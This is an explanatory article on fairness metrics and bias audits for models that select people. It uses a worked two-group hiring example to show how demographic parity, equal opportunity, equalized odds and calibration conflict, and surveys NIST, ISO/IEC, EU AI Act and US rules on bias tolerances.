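# Fairness Metrics and Bias Audits: Which Metrics Conflict and What Audits Can Detect

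## Model bias, risk plans and the basic measurements

Model bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people. The term applies to statistical and machine-learning models that rank, score or select people, such as those an employer uses to sort job applications or a bank uses to decide whom to lend to. Such a model can be accurate on average and still disadvantage one group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

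Organisations that worry about model bias often list it as a risk with two remedies. One is a fairness metric, a number that compares the model's results between groups. The other is a regular bias audit, in which someone tests the model's outputs or outcomes for differences between groups. Both rely on a few counts and the ratios between them.

### What counts as bias

Standards bodies use the word "bias" more neutrally than most people do. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" in comparison to others. Treatment includes predictions as well as decisions. By this definition every working classifier is biased, because one that treated everyone alike would give everyone the same answer.

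ISO/IEC therefore use "fairness" as a separate term for the effects on people, but decline to define it because views of it differ between cultures, generations and political camps. Bias and unfairness do not always occur together. A university that hires mainly people with the relevant qualifications has a biased policy that many would call fair. If it rejected every candidate, its policy would show no bias, but qualified candidates could still call it unfair.

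Bias is systematic, not random. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained in a 2022 report on AI bias that random error may distort a result on any one occasion but balances out on average, whereas bias does not. If a model selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, chance could easily account for the gap, but it is not a serious explanation if the model selects 500 of 1,000 and 300 of 1,000. Bias also doesn't have to be intentional. NIST sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human forms, and none of these requires anyone to be prejudiced.

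Bias can enter through the data, the target, the model or the way people use the model. The data may come from a sample that does not resemble the people the model will evaluate, or may record discriminatory past decisions. More data of the same kind will not help with either problem.

The target, or label, is the recorded version of the outcome that a model's builders want it to predict. An employer who wants to predict good work may have only managers' ratings on file. A model that learns to predict those ratings will reproduce whatever preferences the managers had, yet it will look accurate because the employer also measures its accuracy against the same ratings. The lecture notes for the University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning* point out that the usual definitions of fairness all assume that the target measures what we care about, and that often it does not.

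A model can be biased by inputs that look harmless. ISO/IEC describe a résumé-screening algorithm that favours years of continuous service, which puts carers returning to work at a disadvantage even though its inputs don't identify carers. Deleting the sensitive column, such as sex or race, mostly fails to prevent bias, because the model can reconstruct it from the remaining data. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning illustrates this with browsing history. Visiting one website, Pinterest, had a small correlation with being female, too small to reveal anyone's sex, but visits to many such websites together reveal it fairly well.

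Deleting a protected attribute such as sex from the data can even be harmful. The University of Toronto notes give the example of COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that many US probation departments use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

Finally, people can add bias when they use a model, even one that its builders tested carefully. They may apply it to a population it was not built for. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct information that contradicts it. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, small differences in score can determine who gets an interview. A single system can have several of these faults at once, and ISO/IEC warn that a search for one source of bias is unlikely to uncover all of them.

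### What a risk plan adds to a metric

A risk plan is a document that lists an AI system's risks, with the measure, tolerance, treatment, owner and review date for each. It is similar to a risk register, which NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends as the usual way to record security risks and report them to senior managers. A companion volume, NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), notes that AI risks fit the same model.

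NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary US framework now under revision, also contains counterparts to the entries of a risk plan. In its central chapter, published separately as the *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks organisations to document their risk tolerances, evaluate fairness and bias, plan responses to the most important risks, and decide who is responsible and how often reviews will take place. The chapter treats measuring and managing as separate functions. Measuring only informs managing, which covers all the responses: an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk.

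A fairness metric alone does not mitigate bias. Suppose a hiring model's selection rate for one group falls from 30% to 20% after an update. Measuring the fall does not help the applicants. Their situation changes only if someone has decided how large a fall is too large, what to do when that limit is passed, and who is responsible for doing it.

The first of these decisions is the tolerance, which must be specific enough for a measurement to show that the organisation has exceeded it. In NIST's email example, "no interruption of more than five minutes during core hours" is a tolerance, while "available during the large majority of a 24-hour period" expresses the organisation's general appetite for risk. "Our model treats all applicants fairly" also expresses a general appetite, and no measurement could contradict it.

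The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) also requires an organisation to set its tolerances for correct results before it evaluates the system, and to justify them in writing. The criteria must be testable, and quantitative where they concern the system's outputs. One example is an upper limit on the false positive rate. Setting tolerances in advance seems well worth requiring, because someone who already knows the results can always find a tolerance that the model meets.

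Ferrara describes a standard practice in which a practitioner picks one metric, computes it on a test set and compares the result with a fixed cut-off. One example is the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. This practice supplies a measure and a tolerance but leaves the other entries blank. The table compares a typical vague entry with one that people could act on. Its figures are illustrative.

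| Entry | Too vague to act on | Possible to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Model bias | The model passes over suitable applicants more often in one group than in another |
| Measure | A fairness metric | Share of suitable applicants whom the model selects, by group |
| Tolerance | None stated | A gap of at most 5 percentage points |
| Treatment | Regular bias audit | Recruiters screen by hand until a corrected model is back within tolerance |
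| Owner | The data team | The head of recruitment |
| Review date | Periodically | Every six months, and after any change to the model |

Some risks may need drastic treatment, and the *AI RMF Core* calls for mechanisms, with named responsibilities, to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. An organisation may instead accept a gap, provided it does so openly and documents the remaining risk. Meeting the tolerance does not establish that the system is fair. NIST points out that a system's predictions can be balanced across demographic groups even if people with disabilities cannot use it.

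### From a score to a decision

Most models that select people do it in two steps. First the model gives each person a score, a number that it computes from what is known about them. Then a threshold turns the score into a decision: the model selects those above it and rejects the rest. If X stands for the information about a person and Y for the target, with Y = 1 when the outcome is true, the ideal score is the probability

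r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with characteristics x for whom the outcome is true. Real models approximate this from limited data.

A score can have model bias even if it does not come from machine learning. The *Classification* chapter uses the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, as a crude score for diabetes risk, with a threshold of 30. This nineteenth-century formula tends to give values that are too high for tall people, so its errors fall on them more than on others.

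The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly selecting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, a threshold of one half on the ideal score gives the lowest expected harm. If a wrong selection is worse, the threshold should be higher. Raising it keeps out more unsuitable people but also turns away more suitable ones, unless the score separates suitable from unsuitable people perfectly. An employer may have little choice of threshold, since the number of interview places often fixes it.

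### A hiring model and two groups

A hypothetical hiring model screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these, 500 in group A and 300 in group B are suitable, meaning they would do the job well. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the target outcome is true, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%. The example doesn't specify why the rates differ. The employer may have advertised in places where it reached few of group B's strongest candidates, or group B may have had less access to training. The example also assumes that the employer knows how rejected applicants would have done, which a real employer never would.

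The model selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are suitable, and 300 from group B, of whom 240 are suitable. A confusion matrix sorts people into four cells by the model's decision and whether they are actually suitable. True positives are suitable people the model selects, and false negatives are suitable people it rejects. False positives are unsuitable people it selects, and true negatives are unsuitable people it rejects.

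| Group A | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 500 |
| Unsuitable | 100 false positives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 240 true positives | 60 false negatives | 300 |
| Unsuitable | 60 false positives | 640 true negatives | 700 |
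| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Every rate below is one number from these tables divided by another.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | suitable ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ all suitable | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
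| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ all selected | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all unsuitable | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

The true positive rate and the PPV are easy to confuse, especially here, where both are 80%. They have the same numerator, and they are equal only because this model happens to select as many people from each group as there are suitable people in it. The true positive rate is the chance that a suitable applicant is selected, so it matters most to applicants. The PPV is the chance that a selected applicant is suitable, which is what a hiring manager wants to know about a shortlist.

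The false positive rate also needs care because a false positive can help or hurt the person concerned, depending on what the model selects people for. In hiring, it benefits the applicant, while in criminal justice it can lead to jail. The University of Toronto notes give the example of a risk tool that flags 60% of one group and 50% of another as likely to reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people flagged would reoffend, yet the tool flags 25% of those in the first group who would not reoffend and only 18% in the second. As in the hiring tables, the PPVs are equal and the false positive rates differ, but here the group with the higher rate is the one with reason to complain.

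Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't help much. It is 84% across all 2,000 applicants, 80% in group A and 88% in group B. The higher accuracy in group B comes largely from correct rejections.

The same 2,000 decisions therefore support different verdicts on whether the model is biased. The specimen risk plan allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the groups in the share of suitable applicants selected, and the model passes with a gap of zero. It fails under a 10% cap on false positives because group A exceeds the cap. Suitable applicants have an 80% chance of being selected in either group, and selected applicants are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from. But applicants from group A are much more likely to be selected overall than those from group B, and unsuitable applicants from group A are more than twice as likely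 to be selected as unsuitable applicants from group B.

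## What standards and laws ask a risk plan to measure

The hiring model passes one test of bias and fails another, and the main AI standards and laws don't specify which test should count. Some list metrics that an organisation could use, and several require it to set a tolerance, but the organisation chooses the metric and decides how large a gap is acceptable.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC offer

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers bias under an item called Measure 2.11. Its companion Playbook, a list of suggested actions, gives three general metrics as examples: demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups), equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and equalized odds (equal true positive and false positive rates). It suggests using such metrics "if appropriate", alongside custom ones developed with the communities the system affects. It also recommends checking results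 for people who belong to several groups at once, because a model's results may be fair on average to women and to older applicants but unfair to older women.

The Playbook also suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for differences between groups and decide what to do if the differences exceed those limits. These suggestions cover the measure, tolerance and treatment in a risk plan, but they include no numbers. For tolerances, NIST refers organisations to existing regulations and sector or professional requirements, and otherwise to their own risk-management practice. NIST also holds that no AI system can be free of all risk of bias, so a tolerance of zero is not realistic.

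Parts of this may change when NIST finishes revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Bias is not on that list, so Measure 2.11 may remain, perhaps with different wording.

The ISO/IEC technical report on bias has separate clauses on equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). An employer who applied all four to the hiring model would get one pass and three failures, and could cite the report to support any of these results. The model satisfies equality of opportunity, but its gap in selection rates violates demographic parity, and its gap in false positive rates violates both predictive equality and equalized odds.

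Like any technical report, this one gives information and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. It places acceptance criteria at the inception of a project, before design and development begin.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. Companies can be certified against it. The organisation must assess and treat its AI risks and assess how its systems affect people, but the standard prescribes no fairness metric and no limit on the gap between groups. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but it doesn't show whether the company's hiring model treats two groups alike.

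### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the hiring model would almost certainly count as high-risk.

Two articles of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act matter most for a risk plan. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate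 them. Its data practices must also cover assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so an employer would have to address the difference between good work and managers' ratings of it. Neither article specifies a fairness metric or a number.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026:

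- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Regulation thus delays the requirements for hiring systems by sixteen months. According to its preamble, this is because the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were not ready in time.

The Regulation also widens access to the data that a bias test needs. A company can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers (organisations that use a system, such as the employer here) to process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive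 data once they have corrected the bias. They must also keep it from other parties, which could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor. The article explicitly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament recorded that by October 2026 they had only one such standard in place, on quality management. The two standards relevant here are still drafts.

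The first, prEN 18228, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. Many companies list model bias as a risk because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, which the standard excludes. The two kinds of risk can call for different tolerances, since a gap that harms a small group unlikely to sue may cost a company very little.

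The second draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias itself. Its stated scope, in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording gives the companies a large say in what counts as a problem. The fullest public account of the draft is by a critic, Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. By her account, the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every bias metric at once. It requires providers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They must record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. They must also test the data and the system's outputs, but testing its real-world outcomes is only recommended.

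The draft also places the burden of proof on the provider: tests must show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is until someone shows otherwise. This can matter more than the choice of tolerance. Suppose the employer must show that the gap in true positive rates is below 5 percentage points. At the usual 5% risk of error, that means checking that the measured gap and its 90% margin of error both fit within the limit. With 500 suitable applicants in group A and 300 in group B, the margin is

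1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/300) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The measured gap is zero, so the model just passes. With half as many applicants the margin would be 6.8 points, and the same measured gap of zero would not be enough. If the burden lay on someone trying to prove bias, the model would pass either way, and small samples would help the provider.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Fairness metric | Tolerance |
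|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 2.11 and Playbook | Voluntary, under revision | Several, as examples | Left to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Guidance only | Four with their own clauses | Left to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | None prescribed | Left to the organisation |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 | Law, applying to hiring from 2 December 2027 | None | Left to the provider |
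| prEN 18228 | Draft | None in its scope | Provider must set criteria |
| prEN 18283 | Draft | Provider must choose and justify | Provider must set before testing |

### Colorado's repeal and the US dispute over disparate impact

In the United States, Colorado nearly made risk plans for bias compulsory. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required deployers to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and report to the state's attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the amendments. These requirements never took effect. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that parts of the Act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the federal Department of Justice moved to join the case. Governor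 Jared Polis, who had called the original law a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, signed its replacement on 14 May.

The law replacing the Colorado AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it relies on notices to individuals. A company must tell people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

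These rights could help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they would reveal very little about bias. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant from group B would learn how the model contributed to her rejection, but individual explanations would not show her that it selects 30% of her group and 50% of the other. A separate Colorado privacy law would reveal slightly more about bias. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires some companies that profile people to state in their privacy notices whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

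General discrimination law, including disparate impact law, still applies to hiring models. Under disparate impact law, an employer can be liable for a rule that is neutral on its face but has an unjustified worse effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that US regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring disparate impact. The best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule, is only a rule of thumb.

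Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance creates no new obligations. It says that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that the states will continue to enforce their own civil rights laws.

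An employer therefore faces less risk from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but applicants and state governments can still bring cases, so it would be unwise to stop recording selection rates. The Attorneys General of 14 states also note that a business's specific needs may justify a disparity in hiring. For that reason, the employer should keep its evidence that the model's scores relate to the job.

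### Whether the law should fix a metric

The main argument for setting a metric in law is that a company free to choose its own can pick one its model passes. The employer in the example could choose equal opportunity and truthfully report a gap of zero. The same model fails the four-fifths rule because group B's selection rate is only 60% of group A's. Requiring the employer to explain its choice in writing does not help much, because there are good reasons for either metric. A common metric would also let outsiders compare employers.

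Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people can't contest a choice they never see. Napolitano objects that the bias profile would stay between the provider and the authorities, and that most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. Her example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements in France, where women made up 93% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the listings targeted neither sex. The case became public because the campaign group Global Witness investigated it. Meta defended the system by saying that it aims to reach the people most interested in each advertisement. That aim is also a view of what a fair result would be, and Meta had adopted it without asking anyone else.

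Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, argue that the AI Act hands difficult value judgements to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. An elected legislature seems to have more legitimacy than a technical committee or a software company to decide which kind of equality matters more in hiring.

No single metric suits every use. Equal false positive rates matter a great deal for a tool that can send people to jail, and much less for one that draws up a shortlist. Davis and Schmidt warn that European standards may be too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. Setting a separate metric for each use would partly answer this objection, but lawmakers would have to write a long list and keep it up to date.

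A lack of data is another obstacle. A law that required equal opportunity would oblige employers to find out how many suitable applicants they had rejected, which most do not know. Calculating selection rates requires only the number of applicants and the number selected, so lawmakers may be tempted to mandate that metric because it is the easiest to compute.

Companies also have an incentive to meet a fixed metric with as little effort as possible. NIST warns in general terms that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements. If the law required equal selection rates, the employer could comply by shortlisting 200 applicants at random from the 700 it had rejected in group B. The selection rates would then match at 50%, but only about 17 of the 200 would be suitable, and the employer would have done almost nothing for the suitable people in group B whom the model had rejected.

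A common reporting rule seems easier to justify than a common pass mark. A law could require every employer to publish the same basic counts for each group, along with the metric and tolerance it had chosen in advance. Others could then calculate the metrics they preferred, at least those that don't depend on how rejected applicants would have performed. New York City's hiring law partly does this, since it requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

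### A completed entry for the hiring model

Until a law or standard is more specific, the employer has to make these choices and record them. The entry below completes the specimen in the previous section, using the 2,000 applicants in the example. The tolerance and dates are illustrative.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model passes over suitable applicants more often in one group than in the other |
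| Metric | Equal opportunity: the difference between the groups' true positive rates |
| Reason for the metric | A suitable applicant should have the same chance of selection in either group |
| Tolerance | At most 5 percentage points, including the 90% margin of error |
| Data | All 1,000 applicants from each group in the last round, selected and rejected. Two recruiters judge whether each is suitable, without seeing names, groups or scores |
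| Latest result | 80% in both groups; gap of 0 points, margin of 4.8; within tolerance |
| Also recorded | Selection rates of 50% and 30%, which the employer's lawyers review |
| Action if exceeded | Stop using the model's rejections at once. Recruiters screen by hand until a corrected model passes the same test |
| Action if inconclusive | If the gap is within 5 points but the margin takes it over, judge more applicants before the next round |
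| Owner | The head of recruitment, who has authority to suspend the model |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, and before any new version goes into use |

Getting the data would take the most time. At five minutes per application, the two recruiters would spend about 330 hours between them. A smaller sample would take less time, but the employer could not use it to show that the gap is within 5 points.

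No standard sets the 5-point tolerance, so the employer should be able to defend it, for example by converting it into a number of people. Among the 300 suitable applicants in group B, a 5-point shortfall means the model selects 15 fewer people than it would at group A's rate. An employer who thinks 15 is too many can set a tolerance of 2 points, or 6 people, but would then need almost six times as many applicants to show that the gap is within it, even if the measured gap were zero.

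The recruiters' judgements, like managers' ratings, are only a stand-in for how well people would do the job. Hiding names and groups removes the most obvious route for prejudice, but if the recruiters and the model both mark candidates down for career breaks or unfamiliar universities, the test will not reveal it.

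## Choosing a fairness metric

The employer in the example chose equal opportunity, but researchers have proposed dozens of other fairness metrics. The search is older than machine learning. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers put forward competing definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. Most metrics compare groups, and *Classification* reduces these to three families, which differ in the people they compare:

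- Independence compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other.
- Separation compares people with the same true outcome, such as the suitable applicants in each group.
- Sufficiency compares people with the same result from the model, such as the applicants it selected from each group.

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the person is suitable, and Ŷ = 1 means the model selects them. A vertical bar means "among". So P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the model selects, which is 50%.

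### Independence: demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The hiring model selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails statistical parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists equal acceptance rate and benchmarking among the metric's other names. Some researchers also call it "disparate impact", although the legal concept of that name also covers whether the employer can justify the gap.

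Demographic parity protects each group's share of the places. Because it doesn't depend on the target, it is useful when the target may be unreliable, as with managers' ratings. It also suits cases where every group has an equal claim, such as deciding who sees a job advertisement.

Demographic parity has two well-known weaknesses, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out before proposing other metrics. One is that a company can satisfy it while choosing carelessly in one group, as in the earlier example of 200 applicants shortlisted at random. This can happen without malice. A company that has hired mostly from group A has more data on that group, so its model may be worse at recognising talent in group B. *Classification* describes how the people hired from group B can then do less well on average, giving the group a poor track record.

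The other weakness is that a perfect model fails the test whenever base rates differ. In the example, a model that made no mistakes would select the 500 suitable people in group A and the 300 in group B, so the selection rates would still be 50% and 30%. How much this matters depends on why the base rates differ. If they differ because of where the employer advertised, a failed test is a useful warning about its recruitment, even though the model is not at fault.

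The impact ratio expresses the same gap as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the model also fails the four-fifths rule. To pass, the model would have to select either 100 more people from group B or 125 fewer from group A, but the second option would not help anyone in group B.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC (2024), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, says in the current text that federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are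 small, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicant pool unusual. Suppose 300 of group B's applicants came through an outreach campaign and the model selected none of them. Without the campaign, group B's selection rate would have been 300/700, or 43%, and the impact ratio would have been 0.86, above the 0.8 threshold.

The agencies also start with the whole hiring process, and they usually would not examine the model on its own if later interviews evened out the final job offers. An employer that fails the rule can defend its procedure by validating it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. Under the guidelines, the employer should instead use an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact if one exists.

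The rule may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' legal bulletin *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

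Rescission would remove the accepted method of validating a hiring test, but employers would remain liable under Title VII itself. They could also keep 0.8 as a tolerance in a risk plan, but they would have to justify it themselves.

### Separation: equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

The hiring model passes because its rates are both 80%. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the metric, use the example of loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan regardless of group. A perfect model always passes, so a company can meet the metric by improving its predictions.

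The metric suits decisions where selection is a benefit and the recorded outcome is a fair measure of who deserves it. It places no limit on how the model treats unsuitable people. It also doesn't account for why one group has fewer suitable members, so it makes no adjustment for a group that had worse schools. Its usefulness also depends on the target, and *Classification* even suggests that it may be right to stop using the model when people can't agree on an adequate one.

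Equalized odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The hiring model fails here because it selects 20% of the unsuitable people in group A and 8.6% of those in group B. The employer could close the gap by selecting 80 more unsuitable people from group B, which would be absurd. It could also cut the number of unsuitable people it selects from group A from 100 to 43 without losing any suitable ones, but that would take a better model or better data about group A.

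Hardt and colleagues see this pressure as an advantage. A model that works well only for the majority fails the equalized odds test, so the burden of poor prediction shifts from the disadvantaged group to the company, which can do something about it. Critics reply that when base rates differ, even the best possible model will generally have unequal error rates. Equalizing them can then mean making the model worse for one group than it needs to be. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and that if nobody can reduce them, it is fair to ask whether anyone should use the model for that decision.

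Both sides have a point, and how much weight each deserves depends on how the errors affect people. In a medical test, a missed disease delays treatment and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, so patients have reason to care about both error rates. In hiring, a false positive gives an unsuitable applicant an interview. The difference between 20% and 8.6% is therefore modestly unfair to unsuitable applicants in group B, and the employer may reasonably give it less weight than a gap among suitable applicants.

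### Sufficiency: predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity requires that a selected person be equally likely to be suitable in either group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

The positive predictive value is 80% for both groups, so the model satisfies predictive parity. When this metric is satisfied, a manager reading the shortlist has no statistical reason to doubt the candidates from one group more than those from the other. It is also relatively easy to check, because it requires outcomes only for the people selected. This may be why it appears in so many fields under different names. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies it with the "hit rate" in predictive policing and the click-through rate in online advertising, and *FairBED* (2026) describes it as a growing priority in healthcare.

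Predictive parity takes no account of the people the model rejects. If the model selected only ten people from group B, eight of them suitable, it would still pass with 80% while turning away 292 suitable applicants.

A model can also start to fail a fairness metric without being changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that selection rates and positive predictive values both depend on base rates, so they can change when base rates do. Suppose better advertising raises group B's base rate from 30% to 40%, while the model's true and false positive rates stay the same. The model now selects 320 suitable and about 51 unsuitable people from group B. Group B's positive predictive value rises to 86%, against 80% in group A, so the model fails predictive parity. The impact ratio improves from 0.6 to 0.74, and equal opportunity still holds exactly.

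Calibration within groups extends the idea from decisions to scores. If R is the score, it requires

P(Y = 1 | R = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every group g. Of the people in group A who score 0.7, 70% should be suitable, and the same should be true in group B. *Classification* shows that this is essentially the same as sufficiency. If a score means the same in both groups, relabelling its values is enough to calibrate it.

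The hiring tables contain only decisions, which amount to a score with two values, one for "selected" and one for "rejected". A value of 0.8 is correct for selected applicants in both groups. The model's decisions still fail this metric because no single value is correct for rejected applicants, of whom 20% are suitable in group A (100 of 500) and only 8.6% in group B (60 of 700).

More detailed scores might be calibrated within groups even though the decisions are not, because group B has more applicants with very low scores. Suppose all 500 rejected applicants in group A scored 0.2, while in group B 200 scored 0.2 and 500 scored 0.04. If the scores were accurate, 40 of the 200 and 20 of the 500 would be suitable, for the total of 60 in the table. An employer that keeps its scores should test them as well as the decisions.

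Calibration matters most when people read a score as a probability, as a doctor might when discussing a patient's risk or a lender when setting an interest rate. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores. *Classification* describes a standard random forest model that predicted income from US Census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Ordinary training calibrates scores for each group only if the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through other data.

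A calibrated score can be useless. The employer could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Since these are the base rates, the scores would be calibrated within each group. With a threshold of 0.4, the employer would select all of group A and none of group B.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All these metrics compare averages, so a model can pass them and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. Ferrara gives the formal condition, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012:

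D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d measures how different they are for the purpose of the decision. M(x) is the result for person x, such as a 70% chance of an interview, and D measures the difference between two results. If d is 0.1 for two applicants, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

A strict threshold violates this condition because an applicant just above the threshold always gets an interview and one just below never does, however similar they are. To comply, the employer would need something like a lottery for borderline applicants, with odds that rise gradually with the score.

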